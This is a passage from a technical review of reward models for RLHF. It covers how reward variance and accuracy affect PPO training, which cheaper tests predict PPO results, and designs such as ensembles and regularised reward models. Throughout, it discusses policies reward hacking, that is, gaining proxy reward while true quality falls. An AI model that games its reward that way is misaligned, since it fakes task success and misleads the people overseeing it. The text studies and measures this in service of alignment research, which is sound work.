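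The researchers repeated the experiment in four other settings with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The correlation between variance and gold gain was much weaker there, between 0.26 and 0.41, while the correlation with proxy gain stayed between 0.66 and 0.94. Variance seems to predict how fast a policy gains proxy reward, but whether gold reward also rises depends on accuracy. This explains why the combined measure did better than variance alone in all five settings, though only barely in one.

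### Accuracy on the wrong responses

One reason is that accuracy may be measured on responses that the policy didn't generate. The reward model trained without any on-policy pairs is 13 points more accurate on UltraFeedback's responses than the one trained only on such pairs, but 7 points less accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

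*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. It compares an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes its verdicts with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that uses a small classifier to read verdicts from the network's internal state. The larger judge was slightly more accurate on a general test (88.8% against 87.5%), but the smaller one did much better on science questions like those used for training, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement with the reference labels) of 0.835 against 0.609. GRPO raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643 with the smaller judge and to 0.594 with the larger one. This result would seem paradoxical to someone who had seen only the general test.

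### What changes with longer training

The advantage of a less accurate reward model with high variance is temporary. In the Pythia experiments, when training ran long enough, the gold reward levelled off sooner for policies trained on a proxy than for those trained on the gold reward itself, and it could then decline through reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached the same gold reward with less KL divergence. A comparison after half a pass over the prompts therefore favours reward models that raise the gold reward quickly, even though a more accurate one is the better choice for a run that continues past the peak in gold reward.

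### Different policies, different best reward models

Razin and colleagues also trained six starting policies with four public reward models, using RLOO for one pass over the prompts. The table gives the gain in gold reward, measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's gold scores. "Fine-tuned" policies are base models that the researchers trained on example answers, and "Instruct" policies are the developer's chat versions.

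| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma 2B | GRM-Llama 3B | Tulu 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

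Each of the three smallest policies had a different best reward model, although the top two were nearly tied for Pythia 1B. GRM-Llama was best for all three larger policies. The theorem proves that the best reward model can change with the policy, but these runs give only modest evidence that it often does. Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's lineage had to suit the policy under PPO, though low reward variance is only one possible cause of this.

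RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy for all six policies. Training with it produced the largest proxy gain for every policy, but the smallest gold gain for four of the six.

### When a wrong score helps

A correct score can also slow learning by drawing the policy towards mediocre answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same research group, analyses this for simple policies. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards each response is its probability times its advantage:

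excellent: 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016

mediocre: 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284

At first, training reinforces the mediocre response almost 18 times as strongly as the excellent one. Once the policy produces little besides the mediocre response, its rewards hardly vary and progress stalls. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would be less accurate, but it would move the policy directly towards the excellent one.

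The researchers saw something similar when they used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, giving half the reward for each could leave the policy following only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. In some cases, though, partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed. In separate RLOO runs with 13 reward models and four starting policies, the correlation between reward model accuracy and gold gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

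### Does normalisation solve the problem?

Stretching the scores may not fix slow learning caused by a narrow spread. Razin and colleagues had already put all their reward models on a common scale, and in preliminary runs multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the trends. One likely reason is that their optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of any constant factor.

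Most PPO implementations normalise advantages over a whole batch. This restores the step size if every prompt has a similarly narrow spread, but not if only some do. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have advantages of +1 and −1, and the other half have +0.001 and −0.001, much as the shrunken gold reward would produce. The batch's standard deviation is 0.71, so the normalised advantages are about 1.41 and 0.0014 in size, and the policy still learns almost nothing from the second half.

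PPO's KL penalty and value model make small differences in reward even harder to learn from. With λ = 0.05, making a response 2% more likely than under the starting policy incurs a KL penalty of 0.001, as large as the whole advantage. If the value model's predictions are off by 0.05, the error is far larger than a difference of 0.001, and normalising magnifies both. The argument about reward variance therefore probably applies to PPO too, although Razin and colleagues did not test this.

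GRPO divides by each group's own spread, which would give both halves of the batch advantages of about 1. This could in principle fix the shrunken gold reward, but the researchers report GRPO results only for the public reward models. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division also puts a lower bound on the noise in the gradient estimate, and that this bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. With a hundredth of the variance, the bound is a hundred times as high, other things being equal. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing because it allows larger steps on prompts where the gradient changes slowly, and proves that it speeds up learning under certain assumptions. The two results are compatible, since dividing helps when small differences in score carry real information and hurts when they are mostly noise.

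*ReDit* (2025) cites the variance theorems as a reason to add random noise to rewards, and reports faster learning. However, variance in those theorems means the spread between the scores of different responses. Noise unrelated to the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the faster learning must have another cause, such as extra random exploration.

### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which predates this theory, describes experiments that did use PPO. The researchers trained three T5 language models, all with fewer than a billion parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance (49–69% accurate), factuality (64–77%) and completeness (44–70%). For every task and policy size, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy.

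Reward variance could explain only some of this. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness than the most accurate one did. For factuality, its rewards were less variable according to the paper's results section but more varied according to its discussion. These figures also track rewards during training, not the spread across a starting policy's responses to one prompt. The PPO settings also rescaled the rewards, which would remove most differences in overall scale.

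The researchers suggest overfitting as the cause. But they measured accuracy on test data, where a reward model that had only memorised its training examples would do badly. A reward model could still judge the dataset's answers well but misjudge the policy's answers. On-policy accuracy would reveal this, but the paper doesn't report it.

The judges could also easily misrank policies of similar quality. They were three more reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, and none was more than about a point more accurate than the best reward models under test. Errors that the judges shared with the most accurate reward models are a less likely explanation, because they would have favoured the policies trained on those models.

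Chance may explain much of the paradox. The listed settings include a single random seed, and each task had many moderately accurate reward models but only one that was the most accurate. Suppose there were ten reward models per task and accuracy made no difference. The most accurate one would train the best policy 10% of the time, and it would miss first place in all nine combinations of task and policy size 39% of the time, if the combinations were independent. A plateau like the one Malik and colleagues found among decent reward models, combined with ordinary variation between runs, could produce the same result.

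## Can a cheaper test predict the result of a PPO run?

A cheaper test can often predict roughly which reward models will train better policies with PPO, but it is much worse at predicting whether a particular run will go wrong. The most useful tests compare responses from many different models, or run best-of-n on the policy the developer plans to train. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of only six to ten reward models, so a single unusual run can make a strong correlation weak.

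### Why one human solution against one machine answer predicts poorly

Kim and colleagues looked for a better accuracy test in mathematics, where checking the final answer gives a clear gold reward. They took 14 public reward models and 500 high-school problems from the MATH dataset, and built 16 versions of the test. The versions differed in where the right and wrong solutions came from, how many there were and how the comparison was scored. They then ran PPO with ten of the reward models on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy trained for maths, and with nine on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

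The maths part of RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens because people skip steps, while step-by-step machine versions of the same solutions averaged 407. The GPT-4 answers also tended to be wordy, so a reward model could pass the test just by preferring the shorter text.

One small reward model from OpenAssistant seems to have done this. It gave the correct solution the higher score 95.1% of the time on the original test, but only 20.2% of the time after GPT-4o had rewritten the human solutions step by step. The Mistral policy trained with it was the worst of the ten. The best policy was trained with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored only 66.4% on the original test.

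The table compares six of the 16 designs. The r² value is the share of the variation in one measure explained by a straight line fitted to the other. Kim and colleagues calculate the degree of over-optimisation from best-of-n curves, here with checked answers as the gold reward. The last column is derived from their published scores for the ten Mistral policies.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | r² with degree of over-optimisation | r² with PPO result |
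|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a person | One, by GPT-4 without RLHF | One comparison | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by GPT-4 without RLHF | One comparison | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | Share of nine comparisons | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | One comparison | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Every right one above every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.74 |
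| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Share of nine comparisons | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The largest improvement came from changing the source of the wrong solutions rather than their number. Drawing each wrong solution at random from a pool of models raised the r² with PPO results from 0.28 to 0.73, with one comparison per problem in both cases. When all the wrong solutions came from one model, the r² with the degree of over-optimisation ranged from 0.50 to 0.75, depending on the model. A single model makes characteristic mistakes, and a reward model may happen to be good or bad at detecting them.

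When the test compared one right solution with three wrong ones, its results tracked the degree of over-optimisation much more closely if the wrong solutions came from different models (r² = 0.92) than if they were one solution written in three styles (r² = 0.21).

### Predicting over-optimisation is not the same as predicting PPO

The degree of over-optimisation predicted PPO results well. Based on the published scores, it explains 75% of the variation for the Mistral policy and 82% for the Llama policy. But it requires 1,024 scored responses to each of 500 problems, or 512,000 scores per reward model. The plain best-of-64 result requires 32,000 scores and explains 72% of the variation for both policies, so a developer could get most of the predictive power with a sixteenth of the scoring.

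The strict scoring rule tracked the degree of over-optimisation most closely but was not the best predictor of PPO results. The last two rows of the table show that it did better than the alternative on over-optimisation (0.94 against 0.89) and worse on PPO (0.74 against 0.83). Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing a benchmark only to match their measure of over-optimisation.

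The scoring rules may explain why. Suppose a reward model gets eight of the nine comparisons for a problem right but ranks one wrong solution above one right one. It scores 0% under the strict rule and 89% under the other. Best-of-n keeps only the top response, so one overrated wrong answer can make the final answer wrong, but PPO learns from every response it samples, so a mostly correct ranking is still useful.

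This explanation is plausible, but the difference is too small to rely on. With ten reward models, a standard test for comparing two correlations can't distinguish 0.74 from 0.83. With the Llama policy, the difference is in the same direction but even smaller (0.78 against 0.82). Picking the best of 16 designs on so few reward models also makes the winner look better than it would on new reward models.

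Even a test that predicts the order of the PPO results well can be a poor guide to the size of the gains. Across the ten reward models, best-of-64 accuracy for the Mistral policy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2%, but accuracy after PPO ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%. Two reward models whose best-of-64 accuracies differed by ten points produced PPO policies with the same score. The PPO runs used KL penalties of 0.05 and 0.08, and the paper gives a single score for each policy, so the results don't show whether any of the tests could predict a decline later in training.

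The tests that needed less compute used the same 500 problems that were later used to grade the PPO policies, which is another advantage a developer may not have. Kim and colleagues extended their design to code and safety, but checked those predictions only against best-of-16.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Maths answers can be checked against an answer key, but most users ask for things that don't have one. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, therefore used votes from real users to judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models with 2,555 prompts, each with a checkable answer and 32 responses.

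To validate it, they picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policies then answered users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three unmodified Llama models.

The best policy scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the unmodified model they started from, which scored 1,178, though the differences were within the margin of error. The lowest-scoring policy was trained with the 340-billion-parameter reward model.

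Accuracy on the human choices had a correlation of 0.77 with these scores. RewardBench accuracy had a negative correlation, although all nine reward models had been chosen partly for doing well on it. Measures that averaged over many choices predicted the scores less well than plain accuracy did. For example, how well a reward model ranked the benchmark's 20 language models had almost no relation to the score of the policy it trained. A reward model can rank the language models correctly while misjudging many individual answers, and training depends on how it judges individual answers.

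Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the result better than its average score. They put the scores for each category, such as coding, maths and hard prompts, on a common scale and summarised them by the lowest score, the highest and values in between. For nearly every measure, the correlation rose as they moved towards the lowest score, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80. Suppose one reward model is slightly above average in all six categories, while another is far above average in five and far below in coding. The second has the better average, but these correlations suggest that the first would give the better result.

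The policies were trained with DPO, so none of this validates a prediction about PPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting policy generated 16 responses. The response the reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and another, picked by a random rank, became the rejected one. DPO then trained the policy on those fixed pairs. Training used no scores for responses generated after it began, so it had little chance of exposing new weaknesses in the reward model. In this respect the experiment is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO.

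Frick and colleagues give this as a limitation, and suggest that measures of over-optimisation that predicted little in their experiment may matter more for other algorithms. They explain the result on weak categories by saying that a policy can exploit any weakness during training, an explanation that fits PPO better than it fits their own experiment. With nine reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the increase from 0.77 to 0.80 means very little by itself.

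### Checking a judge's reasons

*R-Align* did use PPO. Its reward models write out their reasons, so a test can check those reasons as well as the verdict. Suppose a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that prefers the first because of its bullet points gets the verdict right, but PPO would train the policy to write bullet points.

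The researchers counted a judgement as correct only if the verdict was right and the reasons matched a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these explanations by summarising human comments for HelpSteer3 and explaining the known labels for the other two benchmarks. It also decided whether the reasons matched, and its decisions agreed well with people's on the 53 judgements they checked (F1 score of 0.90).

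They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each judge. A response earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise, with a limit on length. The first two columns of figures below give the published correlations, across seven judges, with the policies' average score on eight benchmarks. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, exclude RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed.

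| Benchmark | Verdict only, seven judges | Verdict and reasons, seven judges | Verdict only, six judges | Verdict and reasons, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the gap between the two tests on HelpSteer3 comes from one run. Without that run, ordinary accuracy predicts the HelpSteer3 results quite well, and checking the reasons adds only a little.

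The RRM-32B run still matters because avoiding a collapse is one of the main reasons to test a reward model. RRM-32B gave the right verdict on HelpSteer3 74.7% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-14B, whose policy improved. But when RRM-32B's verdict was right, its reasons failed the check 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A developer who checked the reasons would have seen a warning sign that the accuracy scores didn't show. One collapse isn't enough to establish how reliable that sign is, or what failure rate should count as dangerous.

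The seven judges are also not an independent sample. Two were trained by rewarding verdicts whose reasons passed a similar check, and the larger one produced the best policy. This suggests that the training method works, but it also strengthens the correlation. The test also can't be used on an ordinary reward model, which returns only a number.

### How the same ranking can score 0.93 and 0.37

Each pair in *Personalized RewardBench* contains two answers that are good in general, but only one suits the particular user. To test whether accuracy on these pairs predicts PPO results, the researchers trained a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters and no KL penalty. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.37 with the PPO ranking, but its normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) was 0.93. The two figures can differ this much because the comparison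 ranked only six reward models and NDCG depends mostly on which one comes first.

| Reward model | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.329 |

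NDCG gives each reward model a value based on its true rank. Here the values are 63 for the best under PPO, then 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. It divides each value by a number that grows with the predicted rank (1 for first place, 1.58 for second, 2 for third and so on), adds up the results and compares the total with that of a perfect ranking:

benchmark's order: 63/1 + 7/1.58 + 15/2 + 3/2.32 + 1/2.58 + 31/2.81 = 87.6

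perfect order: 63/1 + 31/1.58 + 15/2 + 7/2.32 + 3/2.58 + 1/2.81 = 94.6

The ratio is 0.93. The winner alone contributes 63 points, so any order that puts it first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are reversed. Spearman correlation gives every position the same weight, and the benchmark ranked InternLM2 1.8B last although it came second under PPO, almost level with the winner. About a quarter of random orders would have a correlation of 0.37 or higher.

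NDCG is a reasonable choice for a developer who only wants the single best reward model. But a random guess among six reward models would find the best one time in six, so one success is weak evidence. The researchers defend their rankings by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. This makes each accuracy precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six reward models.

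Best-of-16 predicted the PPO order far better than the benchmark did. Its ranking differs from PPO's only in swapping fourth and fifth place, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. However, it did not show that PPO with two of the reward models would leave the policy worse than before. Under best-of-16, every reward model scored at least 0.179, above the untrained policy's average of 0.136.

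PPO also lowered some scores in individual subject areas, which the averages don't show. After PPO with Skywork 8B, the policy scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions, more than twice its starting score, but only 0.043 on arts and 0.022 on society, both far below where it started. Across six reward models and three subject areas, PPO lowered seven of the 18 scores, while best-of-16 lowered none.

### Avoiding a new training run for each reward model

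Another approach is to prepare a set of policies once and use them to test every reward model. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sequence of policies that should run from worst to best. The method trains policies by imitation but needs no reinforcement learning on the reward models under test.

It starts from pairs of trajectories (recorded sequences of actions), one preferred and one rejected. From the preferred trajectories, it estimates how valuable each action is to an expert. It then trains a first policy to copy the rejected trajectories and moves it towards the expert in small steps, using

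new probability ∝ old probability × exp(advantage / α),

where the advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice, assuming that the expert takes over afterwards, and α sets the size of the step. In theory every step improves the policy, so the order of the policies is known without a gold reward. Each reward model then scores samples from all the policies, and its result is the Spearman correlation between its order and the known one.

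Wang and colleagues tested this on a grid game and a simulated running robot, not on language models. They altered the true reward in several ways, for example by adding a bonus for an irrelevant second goal. On the grid game, the true reward scored 0.98, a version with a small bonus 0.64, one with a large bonus 0.48 and a constant reward −0.94. A simpler test based on pairwise preferences gave the first three the same perfect score. But they based the expected order of the scores on how they had built the rewards, not on training a policy with each one.

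The method assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert who acts optimally under the true reward, and all the rejected ones from one other policy. Language model preference data rarely meet this assumption, because the preferred response is often just the better of two flawed answers, and the responses may come from dozens of models. If the estimate of the expert's values is wrong, the policies may not improve from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues also warn that a high score is meaningful only for the kinds of behaviour that the trajectories cover. None of the policies in the sequence is optimised to maximise the reward model under test, so the method could easily miss an exploit that only such a policy would find.

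*PoEM* (2026) instead combines language models that have already been trained on other reward models. The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why this can work. If a new reward equals 0.7 times one old reward plus 0.3 times another, the formula gives

new policy ∝ (first old policy)^0.7 × (second old policy)^0.3,

which needs no training.

The researchers used this approach to predict the policy that reinforcement learning would produce with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, by combining policies trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. The predicted policy achieved the full gain in reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained policy than a second training run on the same reward model was. This comparison is demanding because it measures the prediction's error against the normal variation between runs.

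Success depends on having old reward models that are closely related to the new one. A weighted sum of the five smaller Skywork models explained 87% of the variation in the new model's scores for responses to the same prompt, while nine reward models from other developers explained only 55%. If a new reward model has a flaw that none of the old ones share, no combination of the old policies will have learned to exploit it.

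### When a PPO run is still needed

A test that takes less compute than a PPO run is enough to reject a bad reward model, provided that a bad model can't easily pass it for the wrong reasons. A best-of-n test is also enough if the developer plans to use best-of-n in the finished product, because the test then matches how the reward model will be used.

Best-of-n on the developer's own policy and prompts is probably the best first test for shortlisting reward models. It explained 72% of the variation in PPO results in the maths experiments and ranked the reward models in almost the same order as PPO in the personalised ones. All the reward models can score the same set of responses, so testing another one doesn't require new responses from the policy. If there is no gold reward for the policy's own responses, accuracy on pairs of responses from varied models is a good alternative. For reward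 models that write out their judgements, checking a sample of the reasons takes little extra effort.

Neither method is reliable for choosing among shortlisted reward models. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well under best-of-n, but when each was used to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO, two of the policies quickly got worse through reward hacking. The RewardBench 2 experiments showed a similar mismatch between best-of-16 and PPO results.

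A PPO run is therefore most worthwhile when the finalists have similar scores, when a reward model comes from a different model family than the policy, or when the planned training is long or has a weak KL penalty. It is the only one of these tests that shows when the gold reward peaks during training. Testing two or three finalists this way takes far less compute than testing every candidate. Each test run should be at least as long as the planned training run.

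## Have reward models built to resist hacking done so under PPO?

Some designs have reduced hacking under PPO, but there is no good evidence that any of them removes it. The clearest PPO results come from experiments on two older designs, ensembles and the Generalizable Reward Model, that tracked the gold reward during training. Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling, published in February 2026, also includes a PPO test but reports only the finished policies' scores. Two recent kinds of adversarial training look promising, but the policies in those experiments were trained with algorithms other than PPO.

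### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same responses. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates will probably get an ordinary score from the others. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies each rule to some invented scores.

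| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Padded answer that four models overrate | 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 0.4 | 2.44 | 0.4 | 1.91 | 1.39 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 2.96 | 2.8 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

The mean score can be higher for the padded answer even when one model scores it very low. Taking the lowest score fixes this, as does subtracting a large enough multiple of the variance from the mean. No rule helps when all five models make the same mistake. This is a real risk here because the models shared a pretrained network and training data, and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining seeds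 disagree more, so an ensemble of those should catch more errors, but it also costs far more to build.

In the PPO test, Coste and colleagues trained their 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps against 44-million-parameter reward models, which were trained on labels from the 7-billion-parameter gold model. They ran the comparison with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

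Without a KL penalty, the gold reward still fell under both cautious rules, but it fell less and ended higher than with a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the decline without noticeably reducing performance. With the noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large. The runs with the small penalty used three PPO seeds, compared with one for the runs without a penalty.

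Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works like early stopping, so the ensemble may only have delayed the decline, while the small penalty kept the policy from reaching it. A developer would still benefit, since a light penalty leaves more room for improvement than a heavy one. But the runs with a penalty don't show that the ensemble's scores stay reliable further from the starting policy, and the runs without a penalty suggest that they don't. Coste and colleagues also chose each method's penalty to maximise its final gold reward, which a developer without a gold reward couldn't do.

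Coste and colleagues repeated the test with larger reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the policy, and doubled the training to 6,000 steps. The cautious rules still did better than a single reward model.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

The scoring layer that replaces a language model's last layer starts with random values. Early in training, its errors send arbitrary corrections back through the network, which can damage what the network learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the old layer alongside the new one. Both layers read the same hidden states, which are the numbers that the network computes from a text. The new layer learns to score responses, while the old one keeps learning to write the preferred ones. The training loss is

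total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss,

with α usually set to 0.01. The second term discourages changes that would make the hidden states useless for writing. The method needs only one reward model and no extra data.

An experiment with just 8,000 comparisons supports the explanation. On HHH-Alignment, a set of pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, ordinary training reached 65.1% accuracy. Training only the layers on top of the frozen pretrained network reached 68.8%, so ordinary training had made the network worse for this purpose. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) reached 71.9%.

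The next table gives accuracy on fixed pairs for 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. Only the first row uses test pairs from Unified-Feedback. The ensemble averages three reward models.

| Test pairs | Ordinary, 40,000 comparisons | Ensemble, 40,000 | GRM, 40,000 | Ordinary, 400,000 | Ensemble, 400,000 | GRM, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
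| Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| RewardBench, average | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 64.8 | 67.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 |

GRM's advantage is largest on HHH-Alignment and mostly larger when data is scarce. But with 40,000 comparisons, GRM was worse than the ordinary reward model at judging reasoning, and with 400,000, the ensemble matched or slightly beat GRM on two of the three outside tests. The gain was much larger for a bigger reward model based on Mistral 7B, whose RewardBench average rose from 68.2% to 78.4% with 40,000 comparisons.

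None of these pairs contains responses from a policy trained to score well, so Yang and colleagues also ran PPO. They trained new reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The policy was Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. It trained for one pass over the same 20,000 examples with no KL penalty, and the gold model then scored its answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

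With the ordinary reward models and the other baselines, including the ensembles of three, the gold reward began to fall early while the proxy reward rose. With GRM, both rewards rose. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the gold reward fell more severely with most baselines, but with GRM it peaked above 1.0 and then did not decline significantly.

This is the strongest success among the PPO tests, because without a KL penalty only the reward model restrained the policy. However, Yang and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used or compare the policies at equal KL divergence. The gold model is also closely related to the proxies, since it supplied their labels and has the same Mistral base as the larger one. The curves would not show an error that those two models both inherited from that base. No outside judge or human graded the policies.

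Razin and colleagues' RLOO experiments offer some indirect support. Two public reward models of this design produced the largest gain in gold reward for five of the six starting policies. But the other two reward models were trained on different data, so the design may not be the reason.

### Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling

An ordinary reward model multiplies thousands of hidden values by positive or negative weights and adds up the results. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace this step with 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative:

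reward = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄ + a constant.

Here θ is how strongly a factor is present in a particular response, and Φ is the factor's weight, which is the same for every response. The network learns a probability distribution for each instead of a single value. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a distribution that favours small values. Factors that don't help predict people's choices should therefore shrink towards zero, leaving a short list that researchers can inspect. The extra layer added only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

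It is less clear why this should remove shortcuts. If longer answers usually won in the training data, length helps predict people's choices, and there is no particular reason for the penalty to suppress it. Still, when Duan and colleagues tested the method on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so the new reward model still preferred the worse answer nearly two thirds of the time.

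The ban on negative values also has a drawback. One of the factors with the largest weights responds both to justified refusals, which deserve the credit, and to unjustified ones, such as a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because its weight can't be negative, the factor can only add to the balloon refusal's score. The reward model can rank that refusal low only if other factors favour the alternative.

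With 40,000 comparisons and the same 2-billion-parameter base as in the GRM experiments, accuracy rose on two new sources, from 70.3% to 83.6% on HHH-Alignment and from 69.1% to 75.2% on MT-Bench. Both results are better than GRM's.

For the PPO test, Duan and colleagues used their method to further train a strong public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. With the resulting reward model, they trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama policies for one pass over 20,000 prompts. They tested the finished policies on eight benchmarks covering maths, reading, general knowledge, code and following instructions. They don't report a gold-reward curve, a KL coefficient or the number of PPO seeds.

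The published averages are wrong for every policy except those trained with the new method. The paper gives 62.8 and 55.7 for the two starting policies, but the eight scores it lists average 67.5 and 62.1. This table uses averages recalculated from the individual scores.

| Reward model used in PPO | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 67.5 | 62.1 |
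| Skywork | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| Three other baselines | 65.9 to 68.6 | 62.6 to 63.9 |
| InfoRM | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 75.0 | 62.3 |

The gains are therefore about 7.5 and 0.2 points, not the 12.2 and 6.6 that the paper reports. For the second policy, four of the five other reward models produced a higher average than the new one. That policy's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 11.8 points.

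The larger gain is also hard to interpret. About 94% of it comes from two benchmarks. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, and accuracy on RACE, a reading test, rose from 66.5% to 83.3%. The other six scores rose by an average of 0.6 points. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts. It more likely began giving answers in a form that the automatic scoring could parse. That may be a real improvement for users, but it is weak evidence about reward hacking.

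Duan and colleagues also had judges compare the first policy with its starting version on Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy in 50% of comparisons and the starting version in 22%, with the rest tied. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which policy had written them. One preferred the trained policy 26 times and the starting version 21 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other preferred the trained policy 25 times and the starting version 10 times. These results suggest that PPO helped, but they don't show that the new design reduced hacking, because nobody compared its policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model.

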